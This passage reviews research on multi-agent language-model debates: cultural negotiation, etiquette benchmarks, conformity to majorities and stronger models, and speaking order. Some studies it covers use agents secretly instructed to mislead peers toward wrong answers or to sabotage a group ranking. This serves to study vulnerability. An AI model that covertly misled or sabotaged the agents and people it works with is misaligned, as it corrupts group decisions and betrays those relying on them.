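Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, also wanted agreement but tried to design a procedure that protected each culture. They based their idea of consensus on the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" and assumed that each side should keep its core principles and compromise only on secondary ones.

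The researchers trained a separate version of Llama-3.3-70B for each of eight countries instead of relying on personas. They used about 150,000 questions and answers generated from the World Values Survey. If 30% of a country's respondents chose an option, about 30% of the training answers to that question reflected it, so minority opinions within the country stayed in the data. The agents did not always resemble their countries. On a standard questionnaire about national values, the Iraqi agent scored 97 for individualism, the American agent 50 and the Danish agent −13, although in surveys of people, Danes and Americans are far more individualist than Iraqis.

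Two agents negotiate over a question such as whether parents should have full control over their children's upbringing. Each starts from one or more guidelines, for example "Respect Family Decisions", and gives each guideline a weight showing how much it emphasizes it. The weights add up to 1. A new guideline g has the utility

U = 5 × Consistency + 5 × Acceptance + 2 × Novelty

Consistency is how similar g is to the agent's original guideline. Acceptance is the weighted average of g's similarity to the other side's guidelines. Novelty is 1 minus g's similarity to the closest of the agent's own earlier guidelines. All the similarities come from a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers.

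The negotiation then repeats two steps. First, a solver looks for weights that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could raise its utility by changing only its own weights. Second, each agent looks for gaps in the other's position and drafts several new guidelines, some adversarial and others more accommodating. It adds the one with the highest utility if that improves on what it has. The process ends when neither agent has a guideline to add.

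### How well negotiation protects core values

Under the instructions, agents must never violate their own values, and this ranks above being acceptable to the other side. The formula gives the two equal weight. Suppose restating the original guideline has a consistency of 1, an acceptance of 0.2 and no novelty, for a utility of 6. A compromise with a consistency of 0.7, an acceptance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.3 has a utility of 7.1. The agent therefore scores higher by compromising, and the formula sets no minimum for consistency. An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee fairness, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues suggest. An agreement can be very lopsided even when neither side can do better by changing its position alone.

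Sentence similarity is also a risky measure of consistency, because sentences about the same subject tend to score as similar even when they take opposite sides. For example, adding "not" to "Leaders should criticize other countries' immigration policies" reverses the position but changes only one word.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary debate and with a method in which each agent revised its answer once to accommodate the other culture. They tested seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries, with these average results:

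| Measure | Negotiation | The two other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 83.88% | 38.87% and 41.00% |
| Value self-consistency | 56.43% | 50.04% and 50.00% |

This acceptance figure, which differs from the one in the utility formula, is the share of topics on which the two agents' perplexities for each other's answers ended up closer together. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. If the perplexities went from 10 and 15 to 40 and 42, the topic would count as accepted, even though each agent now assigned the other's answer a much lower probability than before.

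Value self-consistency is more relevant to whether a view survives. The researchers scored each agent's first and last answers as for, against or neutral on ten basic values, and counted how many scores stayed the same. With negotiation, an average of 5.6 did, compared with 5 for the other methods. This is a small improvement, and more than four in ten still changed. The measure must also be quite noisy, because agents that revised once mostly kept their positions, yet their scores changed on half the values.

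The researchers' strongest evidence is a plot of where negotiations between the American and Thai agents ended. Ordinary debate ended near the American starting position, while the researchers' method ended about halfway between the two starting positions. They attribute the drift in ordinary debate to Western material in the model's original training, which later training on survey answers had not erased.

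In one case, the agents considered whether leaders should publicly criticize another country's immigration policies when these affect their own citizens. In the ordinary debate, the agent representing African-Islamic culture changed its answer from no to yes. In the negotiation, the English-speaking agent moved from advocating for citizens to opposing public criticism, and both sides gave "Respect Sovereignty" the most weight (0.62 and 0.61). One side gave up its answer under both methods, and the main difference was which side did so.

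Zhang and colleagues say that other values, such as human rights, remained present but secondary. The weights suggest that this was largely a product of the method, which mixes the weights with an even split after each equilibrium to prevent extremes. If the equilibrium put all the weight on sovereignty and the mixture was half and half, an agent with four guidelines would end up with 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 on sovereignty and 0.125 on each of the others. The English-speaking agent's published weights are 0.62, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13.

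In the negotiation about parental control, the English-speaking agent ended with a weight of 0.67 on its original guideline, "Respect Personal Autonomy". The African-Islamic agent's weight on "Respect Family Decisions" fell from 1 to 0.23, and most of its weight went to a new guideline that combined cultural values with individual freedoms. Its position still gave parents significant influence, but the African-Islamic agent, the one closest to the Indian agent in the invented example, made most of the concessions.

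The method has only been tried with two agents, so neither side could be outnumbered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups would need new utility functions. If a designer averaged acceptance over the other four members in a group of five with one dissenter, the dissenter would have the most to gain by changing its position, because each agent in the majority would already agree with three of the others.

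## Pairs of models debating etiquette in 75 countries

The strongest evidence that discussion can help less-represented cultures comes from *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), by Dayeon Ki and three colleagues at the University of Maryland. Pairs of small models, neither representing a culture, judged whether someone's behavior in a story was acceptable in a given country, commented on each other's answers and answered again. Their accuracy rose, and the gap between English-speaking countries and most other regions narrowed a little.

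### Stories with a marked answer

The stories came from NormAd-ETI, a benchmark that Rao, Yerukola and colleagues built in *NormAd* (2024). They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with community members. GPT-4 Turbo turned the norms into short stories about eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners, each with a one-sentence rule. After several checks, 2,633 stories remained.

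In the 943 "Yes" stories the character follows the rule, and in the 875 "No" stories the character breaks it. In the 815 "Neither" stories the rule is unrelated to what the character does, because Rao and colleagues took it from a different cultural region. Two graduate students who could see the rules chose the marked answer for 95.6% of a sample of 480 stories.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that the prompt offers "neither" as an option without explaining it, so a model may take it to mean that the case is ambiguous. A model can also correctly judge that an action is rude in the country and still be marked wrong because the rule concerns something else.

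### One story from first answer to verdict

Ki and colleagues used seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some work mainly in English, some in English plus Korean or Chinese, and some in many languages. The researchers ran all 21 possible pairs on every story. Both agents saw the country, the story and the rule, which the prompt described as "always accurate".

In a story set in Italy, Emily arrives at a friend's house 45 minutes late, brings flowers and compliments the decor. The rule is that guests should take off their shoes before entering a home. The story never mentions shoes, so the answer marked correct is "Neither".

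Yi-1.5 first answered "Yes", but objected that Emily had kept her shoes on. SeaLLM-3's first answer was wrong too. Each agent then read the other's answer and wrote short feedback, and both wrote that Emily should have removed her shoes. After reading this feedback, Yi-1.5 answered "No" and SeaLLM-3 answered "Neither". Because they disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, read the whole exchange and chose "Neither". If the two agents had agreed, their answer would have been final even if it was wrong.

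The procedure reached the marked answer here even though both agents had criticized Emily for something that isn't in the story.

### How much the debate added

These are the average accuracies across the seven models or the 21 pairs:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, country but no rule | 48.6% |
| One model, with the rule | 66.9% |
| One model, after reflecting on its own answer | 68.9% |
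| Debate, choosing at random when agents disagree | 71.8% |
| Debate, with the larger model as judge | 76.3% |
| The larger model alone, with the rule | 79.2% |

The judged debate scored higher than either model did alone in 20 of 21 pairs. The exception was Yi-1.5 with Aya-23, which scored 69.9%, compared with 70.7% for Yi-1.5 alone. Yi-1.5's own final answers in that pair were right only 54.8% of the time.

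Supplying the rule raised accuracy by about 18 points, and debate added another nine. About half of those nine points came from the agents' revised answers and half from the judge. The judge therefore matters more than Ki and colleagues suggest when they write that debate primarily improves the individual models.

A designer who has the larger model would usually get more accurate answers by asking it directly. Only two of the 21 debating pairs beat its solo score, both with 79.7%. The researchers had told the larger model to base its verdict solely on the debate, so it could not openly use its own judgment. Newer models also do better alone. On a corrected version of the benchmark, Singh and colleagues measured 89.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 92.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both with the rule in the prompt. The 2025 experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about whether models can correct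 each other than as a guide to getting accurate answers.

Longer debates didn't improve accuracy for Llama-3 and Gemma-2, the only pair that Ki and colleagues tested in them. Accuracy was 79.7% after one round and between 78.5% and 79.5% after two to five. Llama-3 itself got worse, partly because it fell into repetitive loops.

When each agent could choose between commenting on its partner's answer and reflecting on its own, the average was slightly lower, at 75.6%. The best pair reached 80.4%, but InternLM-2.5 fell to 28.3% when paired with Gemma-2, less than the 31.0% it would have scored by answering "Neither" every time.

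### From wrong to right, and from right to wrong

Before the debate, the two agents usually disagreed. Ki and colleagues' counts cover 55,293 debates:

| | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 29.5% | 63.7% |
| One right, one wrong | 56.0% | 18.8% |
| Both wrong | 14.5% | 17.5% |

The agents were moving toward the marked answer, not just toward each other. The share with both agents right grew about eleven times as much as the share with both wrong, whereas the two shares would have grown equally if agents had simply copied each other at random. These are net changes, so they leave out some movement in each direction, but the researchers report that it was rare for both agents to switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

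However, some of the improvement only recovered accuracy that the models had without debating. At most 57.5% of the first answers in the debates were right, compared with 66.9% when the same models answered in one word without debating. The debate prompt also asked for a short explanation, which may have made the answers worse or harder to score.

Accuracy improved most on the "Neither" stories, where an agent has to notice that the rule is irrelevant. In one story set in Taiwan, the rule is about punctuality, but the story is about a guest who stays seated while her hosts stand to eat. Llama-3 and Yi-1.5 both began with "No". They then agreed that the rule didn't apply and changed to "Neither", the correct answer, without changing their opinion of Taiwanese manners. Yi-1.5 still maintained that the guest had been impolite by Taiwanese standards.

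A better prompt might achieve some of the same gain. When Singh and colleagues gave seven other models the rule and the original question, the models recognized 47% of the "Neither" stories. Adding a sentence that allowed "Neither" as an answer, without defining it, raised this to 66%. A short definition raised it to about 80% but lowered accuracy on the other stories by 13 points.

### Results by cultural group

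Ki and colleagues measured fairness between cultures with a ratio they call cultural group parity:

Parity(g) = Acc_g / Acc_b

A group's parity is Acc_g / Acc_b, where Acc_g is the accuracy for group g and Acc_b is the accuracy for the group with the highest average, the English-speaking countries. A parity of 1 means the two accuracies are equal. If a model is right on 80% of English-speaking stories and 72% of Latin American ones, Latin America's parity is 72/80, or 0.9.

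| Cultural group | One model, no rule | One model, with rule | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Orthodox Europe | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.880 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| Latin America | 0.887 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| West and South Asia | 0.894 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Confucian | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.972 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.976 |
| English-speaking | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
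| Average | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.972 |

Debate brought six of the seven other groups closer to the English-speaking one and left the Confucian group about where it was. Average parity after debate was slightly higher than the 0.964 that the larger model, which judged the debates, reached alone. Telling a model the local custom helped less-represented cultures far more than letting it discuss the custom with another model. Supplying the rule raised average parity by 0.055, and debate then added 0.012. For the African-Islamic group, the rule added 0.113 and debate 0.015.

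The researchers also highlight Gemma-2 with Aya-23, whose average parity was 0.994. This pair was among the best-scoring of 21, and each country has only 30 to 40 stories, so another set of stories would probably give a less impressive figure. Which countries some rows cover is also uncertain, because the paper's list of groups puts India under African-Islamic and Chile and Samoa under West and South Asia, and the list's story counts don't match those in the results.

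### When both models make the same mistake

To see how far two models' knowledge complements each other, Ki and colleagues calculated how often at least one model in a pair was right when each answered alone. The average across pairs was 81.9%, and it reached 91.6% for EXAONE-3 with Aya-23. That pair scored 77.5% after debating, which means the debate often lost a correct answer that one of the models had given alone.

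On the remaining 18.1% of stories, both models were wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 11% of stories, so models with different training still share many errors. Debate did little to reduce these shared errors. Both agents were wrong on 17.5% of stories in their final answers, compared with 14.5% in their first answers in the debates and 18.1% when they answered alone. The judge does not review a story when both agents give the same wrong answer. Stories on which both agents were wrong could account for nearly three-quarters of all the errors that remained after judging.

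Shared mistakes also became more common in some regions than in others:

| Cultural group | Both wrong at first | Both wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox Europe | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Catholic Europe | 13.7% | 18.0% |
| African-Islamic | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Confucian | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Latin America | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Protestant Europe | 15.8% | 17.7% |
| English-speaking | 13.9% | 15.5% |
| West and South Asia | 16.6% | 16.4% |

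The paper's text gives 19.1% as the Confucian group's share of correct final decisions, but according to the counts, it is the share of debates in which both agents were wrong. That share rose by 4.7 points for Orthodox Europe and 1.6 points for English-speaking countries. Parity still improved because the share of debates in which both agents were right grew much more.

In a story set in India, a guest declines a cup of tea, and the agents are given the rule that guests should accept what the host offers. Llama-3 and SeaLLM-3 both began with the correct answer, "No". SeaLLM-3 then suggested that declining could be a personal preference rather than a lack of appreciation, and the models finished with "Yes" from Llama-3 and "Neither" from SeaLLM-3. One story can't establish a pattern, but here both models dropped the host's custom in favor of individual choice without a majority pushing them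 to do so.

Ki and colleagues chose models with different training, hoping each would catch the other's mistakes. The three pairs whose mistakes overlapped least averaged 77.2% after debate, and the three whose mistakes overlapped most averaged 73.7%. This fits their idea, but EXAONE-3 was in all three low-overlap pairs and Aya-23 was in all three high-overlap pairs, so the difference may reflect those two models. A better test would have two copies of one model debate each other, which they did not try. Their closest comparison is self-reflection, in which an agent works alone and never reads another agent's answer.

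### Why these agents had less to lose

In the invented example, the Indian agent is the group's only source for its view, so the view can disappear when that agent changes its answer. In this experiment, both agents have the relevant custom in their prompts and neither represents the country, so an agent can switch from "Yes" to "No" without the country losing a representative. The switch can also correct a mistake, because each story has an answer marked as correct.

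Each agent also faced a single opponent instead of a majority, and Asch's students seldom gave way to just one person. An agent with the right answer could point to a sentence its partner could also read, whereas the Indian agent can only report what people in India might think.

A designer could turn the example into this kind of story by adding the rule "Grown children should live near their ageing parents" and asking whether the woman's move abroad is acceptable in India. Any agent could then answer "No", whatever its persona, but the designer would already have decided which view counts as India's. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only each country's dominant customs.

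In a story set in Greece, where the rule is to arrive a little late, a guest comes on time. Yi-1.5 first gave the benchmark's answer, "No", then switched to "Neither" after both agents noted that individual hosts may differ. The benchmark counts this as an error, although some Greek hosts presumably do like punctual guests. Debating models could therefore score 100% on these stories and still leave out every minority view within the 75 countries.

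The debates also don't show whether two models can pool what they know about a culture, because the prompt always contained the rule. A test of that would name only the country and leave out the "Neither" stories, which make no sense without a rule. Singh and colleagues tested single models this way, scoring each by the share of acceptable actions it accepted plus the share of unacceptable ones it rejected, minus 1. A model that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.88, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.57 and the small Ministral-3B 0.10. A weaker model could therefore learn a lot from a stronger one, if it could tell which was stronger.

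## Undecided agents facing larger camps and stronger models

In the etiquette debates, agents could settle a disagreement by checking the story against a rule they had both read, which isn't possible with political questions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 2,600 debates on political questions in front of a neutral language-model moderator and report that it tended to side with the larger camp and with the more capable model.

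### Two camps and a moderator

The debates were about whether to introduce a universal basic income, relax immigration rules, keep the death penalty, cut back elite education and enforce equal pay by law. One camp argued for the proposal and the other against it. The debaters were instructed that their values "must never waver". The moderator always ran on GPT-4o. After each of three turns, it summarized the discussion and picked the debater it agreed with and found most persuasive.

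The conformity rate, the study's measure of stance, is the share of turns in which the moderator picked a debater from the camp in favor. It doesn't show how far the moderator's opinion moved, because the moderator stated no opinion before the debate.

GPT-4o had leanings of its own. In a separate test, it read a short case for and against each proposal and could decline to choose. It supported basic income 65% of the time and opposed it 1% of the time, but supported the death penalty 7% of the time and opposed it 38% of the time. To cancel out these leanings, Choi and colleagues ran two versions of each contest, with the larger or stronger camp arguing for the proposal in one and against it in the other.

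They used four pairs of models, each with a stronger and a weaker member: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, Qwen2.5-14B and 7B, and Qwen2.5-7B and 3B. In 2,000 of the debates, each camp had one or two members. The table shows how often the moderator picked the camp in the first column, and how often it would have done so by choosing a debater at random. (The paper lists one of the contests between weaker models as having stronger ones, apparently by mistake.)

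| Camp | Opponents | Arguing for | Arguing against | Average | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stronger | One stronger | 63.5% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Two weaker | One weaker | 72.1% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| One stronger | One weaker | 74.3% | 60.2% | 67.3% | 50.0% |
| Two stronger | One weaker | 83.2% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| One stronger | Two weaker | 66.3% | 57.8% | 62.1% | 33.3% |

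In the last row, number and capability pulled in opposite directions, and the single stronger debater won most of the turns.

### How much number and capability mattered

The evidence that the moderator conformed to the majority is weak. A camp of two supplies two of the three debaters, so a moderator choosing at random would pick it two-thirds of the time. When both camps ran on the same model, the moderator picked the larger camp slightly less often than that. The significance test checks whether a camp wins more turns with two members than with one, and random choice would easily produce a significant result.

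In repeats of some contests with reworded topics, the larger camp averaged 72.1% with stronger models and 69.6% with weaker ones, a little above the random rate. But the moderator may have chosen a side first and then named a debater from it, in which case the right comparison is 50% and the larger camp had a real advantage. Asking the moderator which side it agreed with, instead of which debater, would have avoided this ambiguity.

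In the other 600 debates, one debater faced two, four or eight opponents. The moderator sided with the majority more often as the majority grew, especially when the debaters ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Picking a debater at random would also favor the majority more often as it grew, 67%, 80% and 89% of the time respectively.

The advantage of stronger models is more robust, since it appears whichever comparison is right, but its size depends heavily on one pair of models. According to the appendix, Qwen2.5-7B won 83% of turns in one-on-one debates against the 3B version, while the stronger model won 57% to 63% in the other three pairs. The researchers suggest that very small models may not be able to debate realistically. Rewording the topics also reduced the stronger model's average share in one-on-one debates from 67.3% to 57.3%.

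Choi and colleagues compare the two influences using partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

Here SS_effect is the variation in the conformity rate that one factor accounts for, and SS_error is the variation that none of the factors accounts for. The result was 0.068 for number, usually considered a moderate effect, and 0.1665 for capability, usually considered a large one. But these values depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. A comparison that included camps of eight but left out the 3B model might have found a larger effect for number than for capability.

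### Four meanings of "assertive"

Calling the winning debaters "more assertive" could mean that they are more capable, sound more confident, argue better or say more. Choi and colleagues changed only the model, and a stronger model may also sound more confident and argue better, so their results can't separate these explanations. A limit of 256 tokens per message, or about 200 words, kept differences in length small.

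*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) varied several of these qualities separately. A "representative" agent read a question that had a correct answer, along with five peers' answers and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Some peers were secretly instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The representative had not answered beforehand, so it too had no position to defend.

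GPT-4o answered science and mathematics questions less accurately as more peers tried to mislead it. It was right 53.8% of the time with no misleading peers, 47.8% with two, 41.2% with three and 19.5% with five. Each misleading peer also replaced one that was trying to answer correctly, so GPT-4o had fewer sources of good information as well as more opposition.

More capable peers were usually more misleading. When three peers argued for a wrong answer to exam questions, a representative running on Qwen2.5-7B was right 29.9% of the time if the peers ran on the same model, 22.6% if they ran on Qwen2.5-14B, and 25.2% if they ran on GPT-4o, the most capable of the three. Ko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o misled the representative less than Qwen2.5-14B did because text from a model's own family influences it more. Capability mattered much less when only one of the five peers was misleading.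 Moving that peer from the 7B to the 14B model lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 37.6%.

An agent can also gain influence by being described as capable. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, showed three small open-weight models an argument against their previous answer and varied how they described the agent that wrote it. They measured the odds of each model choosing the new answer over its old one. Changing the writer's track record from poor to strong multiplied these odds by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the writer from a member of the public to a professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A nationality label is probably more like a job title than a track record, since it doesn't show how often the agent has been right about its country.

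*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tests the effect of a confident tone fairly directly. One peer gave a wrong answer, and the researchers varied what came with it. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The percentages are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
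|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Claiming to be right made little or no difference to GPT-4o but substantially affected Qwen3-Plus. Ko and colleagues' results were also mixed. Telling misleading peers to present themselves as trustworthy experts lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on exam questions but not the 7B model's. However, the comparison group was already told to be persuasive, and some of its prompts asked for an authoritative tone, so the test could detect only the effect of additional confidence.

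Plausible reasoning was the most effective addition to a message for all three models in the table, though it also made the message longer. Batra and colleagues separated the effects of reasoning and answers by removing one or the other from real messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only a peer's answer multiplied the odds of adopting that answer by 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. On questions about values, reasoning accounted for 66% to 70% of the two effects combined across the three models. Good arguments therefore seem to matter even where no answer is correct. In Atif and colleagues' experiment, however, telling agents to be persuasive was associated with personas misrepresenting their own values.

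The reasons an agent gives for changing its mind may come after the decision. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that eventually changed their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% of agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone.

The effect of a longer argument depended on the question. Ko and colleagues had a single misleading peer expand its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, or from about 50 words to 250. This lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by about ten percentage points on questions about gender and race where the text clearly gave the answer. It had almost no effect where the right response was that the text did not give the answer, and lowered accuracy by less than two points on exam questions. In *When Order Matters*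 (2026), telling agents to be extraverted generally made them write longer justifications, but did not consistently make them more or less influential.

### Groups that know who the expert is

Unlike a moderator that must pick one debater, a group in open discussion can compromise. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that groups often compromise even when they know that one member is better informed. In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One of them had NASA's explanation of how useful each item was. After four rounds of discussion, the group's ranking had 79% more error than this expert's own ranking. Telling the others who the expert was did not reduce the gap, which was then 82%.

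The transcripts show that compromise was the reason. In one group, the expert explained that a portable heater was not very useful because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Groups tended to do worse the more they compromised, and better when their members deferred to the expert. In larger groups, the expert's knowledge had even less influence. Compromising also offered some protection against sabotage, since an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

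Pappu and colleagues overstate the problem on standard benchmarks. They write that groups fell 6.3% to 41.1% short "even when told who the expert is", but those figures come from groups that were not told. The shortfall is also measured against a perfect score, in which a question counts as right if any member could answer it alone. Groups that knew which member was best suited to each question fell 4% to 24% short, and they beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

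In a group of national personas, each agent is supposed to be the expert on its own country. Pappu and colleagues tested a similar division of knowledge in a task where agents chose a student president and each had private information about one candidate. Naming the experts reduced the group's excess error from 66% to 17%, but it made little difference in the two survival tasks. A group might therefore accept the Indian agent's account of what people in India think, but when advising the woman, it could still settle on a compromise that no one in India proposed, such as taking the job for a year.

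### Why agents change their answers

An agent that changes its answer after hearing an argument might have changed it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* gives the most detailed breakdown of such changes so far. It covers 5,200 cases, from five GPT-4o agents each answering 1,040 questions, and sorts them by what the agent did in the runs with and without peers.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
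|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but switched to a peer's after seeing only answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Switched to a peer's answer only after also seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

The researchers call the 960 cases strict conformity. They make up 29.3% of the cases in which the agent had kept its answer when alone. Twice as many agents changed their answer when alone.

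The categories measure cause only roughly. An agent that changed its answer when alone counts as unstable, even if it would also have followed its peers, so the 960 leave out some conformity. They may also include some agents that switched by chance, because keeping an answer once doesn't prove that an agent is settled on it. When the researchers asked agents the same questions from another benchmark three times, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed.

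How often agents change their answers also depends on the instruction and the model. Agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Without peers on the main benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

Seeing reasoning did not make the switches noticeably more accurate. Of the 960 switches after seeing only answers, 349 went from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong. Of the 487 that happened only after agents saw reasoning, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. A majority vote of the five agents was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions after they had read each other's reasoning, the same as after they had reconsidered alone.

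### Agents with a position to lose

The moderator in Choi and colleagues' debates had no assigned position, so its choices aren't evidence that a committed minority gives way. They are more relevant to an agent that reports a group answer, like the chat manager in Baltaji and colleagues' debates. Such a manager might report "go" because the agents arguing for it were more capable, even if the Indian agent argued for "stay" throughout. That can't happen when all the personas run on the same model. But in groups that mix models, like those Xu and colleagues assembled, a culture could lose influence because its persona ran on the weakest model.

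Unlike the undecided agents, the debaters had positions they could abandon. Choi and colleagues let them end a debate by declaring "complete agreement" with the other side, and report that some debaters in smaller or weaker camps did so despite being instructed never to waver. In the published example, an agent arguing for more immigration conceded to a single opponent running on a stronger model. The researchers don't say how often debaters conceded.

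Batra and colleagues report figures for groups of three in which two agents started with one answer and the third with another. When these groups became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. But no persona or instruction gave the dissenters a reason to hold out, and the questions had correct answers, so some dissenters were right to change.

Stubborn agents can affect a group in quite different ways. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making up to 10% of agents stubborn often prevented consensus but barely moved the average opinion toward theirs. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the majority's opinion shifted steadily as the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%. In both studies the researchers made these agents stubborn, so the results don't show whether an Indian persona would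 hold firm on its own.

According to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), agents acting as advisors rarely reversed a position once they had stated it. The outcome then depended largely on the group's structure and its rule for combining opinions. In one group with a leader, the result matched what the leader had believed beforehand. If the Indian agent were as firm as these advisors, whether its view prevailed might depend less on how well it argued than on whether it led the group.

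## Who speaks first

Even in a group without a leader, one agent can have more influence than the others because it speaks first. In a sequential discussion, agents take turns and each one reads everything written before its turn, so only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else. In a simultaneous round, no agent sees the others' answers until the next round begins.

### The same five opinions in two formats

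In the invented example, four agents privately answer that the woman should go, and the Indian agent privately answers that she should stay. Suppose each of the five gives the answer supported by most of the messages it has read, and gives its private answer only if it has read no messages or they are evenly split.

| Format | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, Indian agent first | Five "stay" | Five "stay" |
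| Sequential, Indian agent last | Five "go" | Five "go" |
| Simultaneous | Four "go", one "stay" | Five "go" |

When the Indian agent speaks first, the next agent reads only its answer, "stay," and repeats it, and the rest do the same. When it speaks last, it reads four answers of "go" and never states its own view. When all the agents answer simultaneously, it states its view once, then drops it after reading the other answers.

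Real agents are usually less suggestible. If each gave way only when at least two more answers opposed its view than supported it, the Indian agent could no longer win over the group by speaking first. It would still say "stay" if it spoke first or second, but if it spoke third or later, it would say "go" from the start. If all the agents gave their first answers at the same time, it could still state its view.

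Order can still matter in simultaneous rounds, because each agent reads the others' answers as a list. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) varied the order of this list in groups of ten agents answering questions that had correct answers. Listing the correct answers last raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 87.2% to 90.4%. Later answers had more influence whether they were right or wrong. Randomly shuffling the list did not significantly change accuracy compared with a fixed order, so a designer can shuffle it to avoid favoring one agent.

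### One strong agent and two weak ones

In a sequential discussion, the agent that speaks early has an advantage. *When Order Matters* tested this with two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, for example two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Gemini 3 Flash agent. Ten such combinations answered 798 multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the stronger agent either first or last, and the majority of their last answers became the group answer.

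The researchers measured influence only on questions where the two models had given different answers when asked alone, and where the group ended up with one of those two answers. This was about 45% of questions. The strong agent's influence was

Influence = (questions where the group gave the strong model's answer) / (questions where it gave either model's answer)

| | Strong agent last | Strong agent first |
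|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 58.83% | 79.84% |
| Weak agents' influence | 41.17% | 20.16% |
| Group accuracy | 66.43% | 68.78% |

The weak agents had twice as much influence when they spoke first. The order changed which side won on nearly one question in ten (21% of 45%), but accuracy changed by only 2.3 points, so accuracy alone understates the effect. For questions without a correct answer, influence is the more relevant measure.

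On these questions, the strong agent was much like a lone dissenter, since its two opponents ran on the same model. But it was also more capable than its opponents, and the Indian agent may not be. A regression in *When Order Matters* shows that order mattered more when the models were closer in ability. Extending its fitted lines to equally capable models suggests that the lone agent would win about 69% of disagreements if it spoke first and 40% if it spoke last. This is a large extrapolation, because the average gap in accuracy was 21 points, but equally capable models are the closest match to five personas on one backbone model.

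A strong agent that spoke last read two opposing answers before its first message, while one that spoke first gave its answer before reading either. Some of the 21-point difference may therefore come from the number of opponents. The researchers did not have the strong agent speak second, after reading only one answer.

They did test whether personality instructions could make up for speaking last:

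| Instruction, with the strong agent last | Change in its influence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 points | +1.64 points |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more | +12.60 | +0.80 |

Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered 45% of the influence it had lost by speaking last. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well raised the recovery to 60%, but accuracy was lower than with the first change alone, probably because the weak agents' corrections sometimes helped.

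Whichever side was told to be extraverted or introverted lost about three or four points of influence. Any personality prompt may reduce an agent's influence somewhat. If so, being disagreeable helped the strong agent more than the table shows.

A disagreeable Indian agent might hold out longer but, like Atif and colleagues' unreceptive personas, represent its assigned values less well.

### Six orders in political debates

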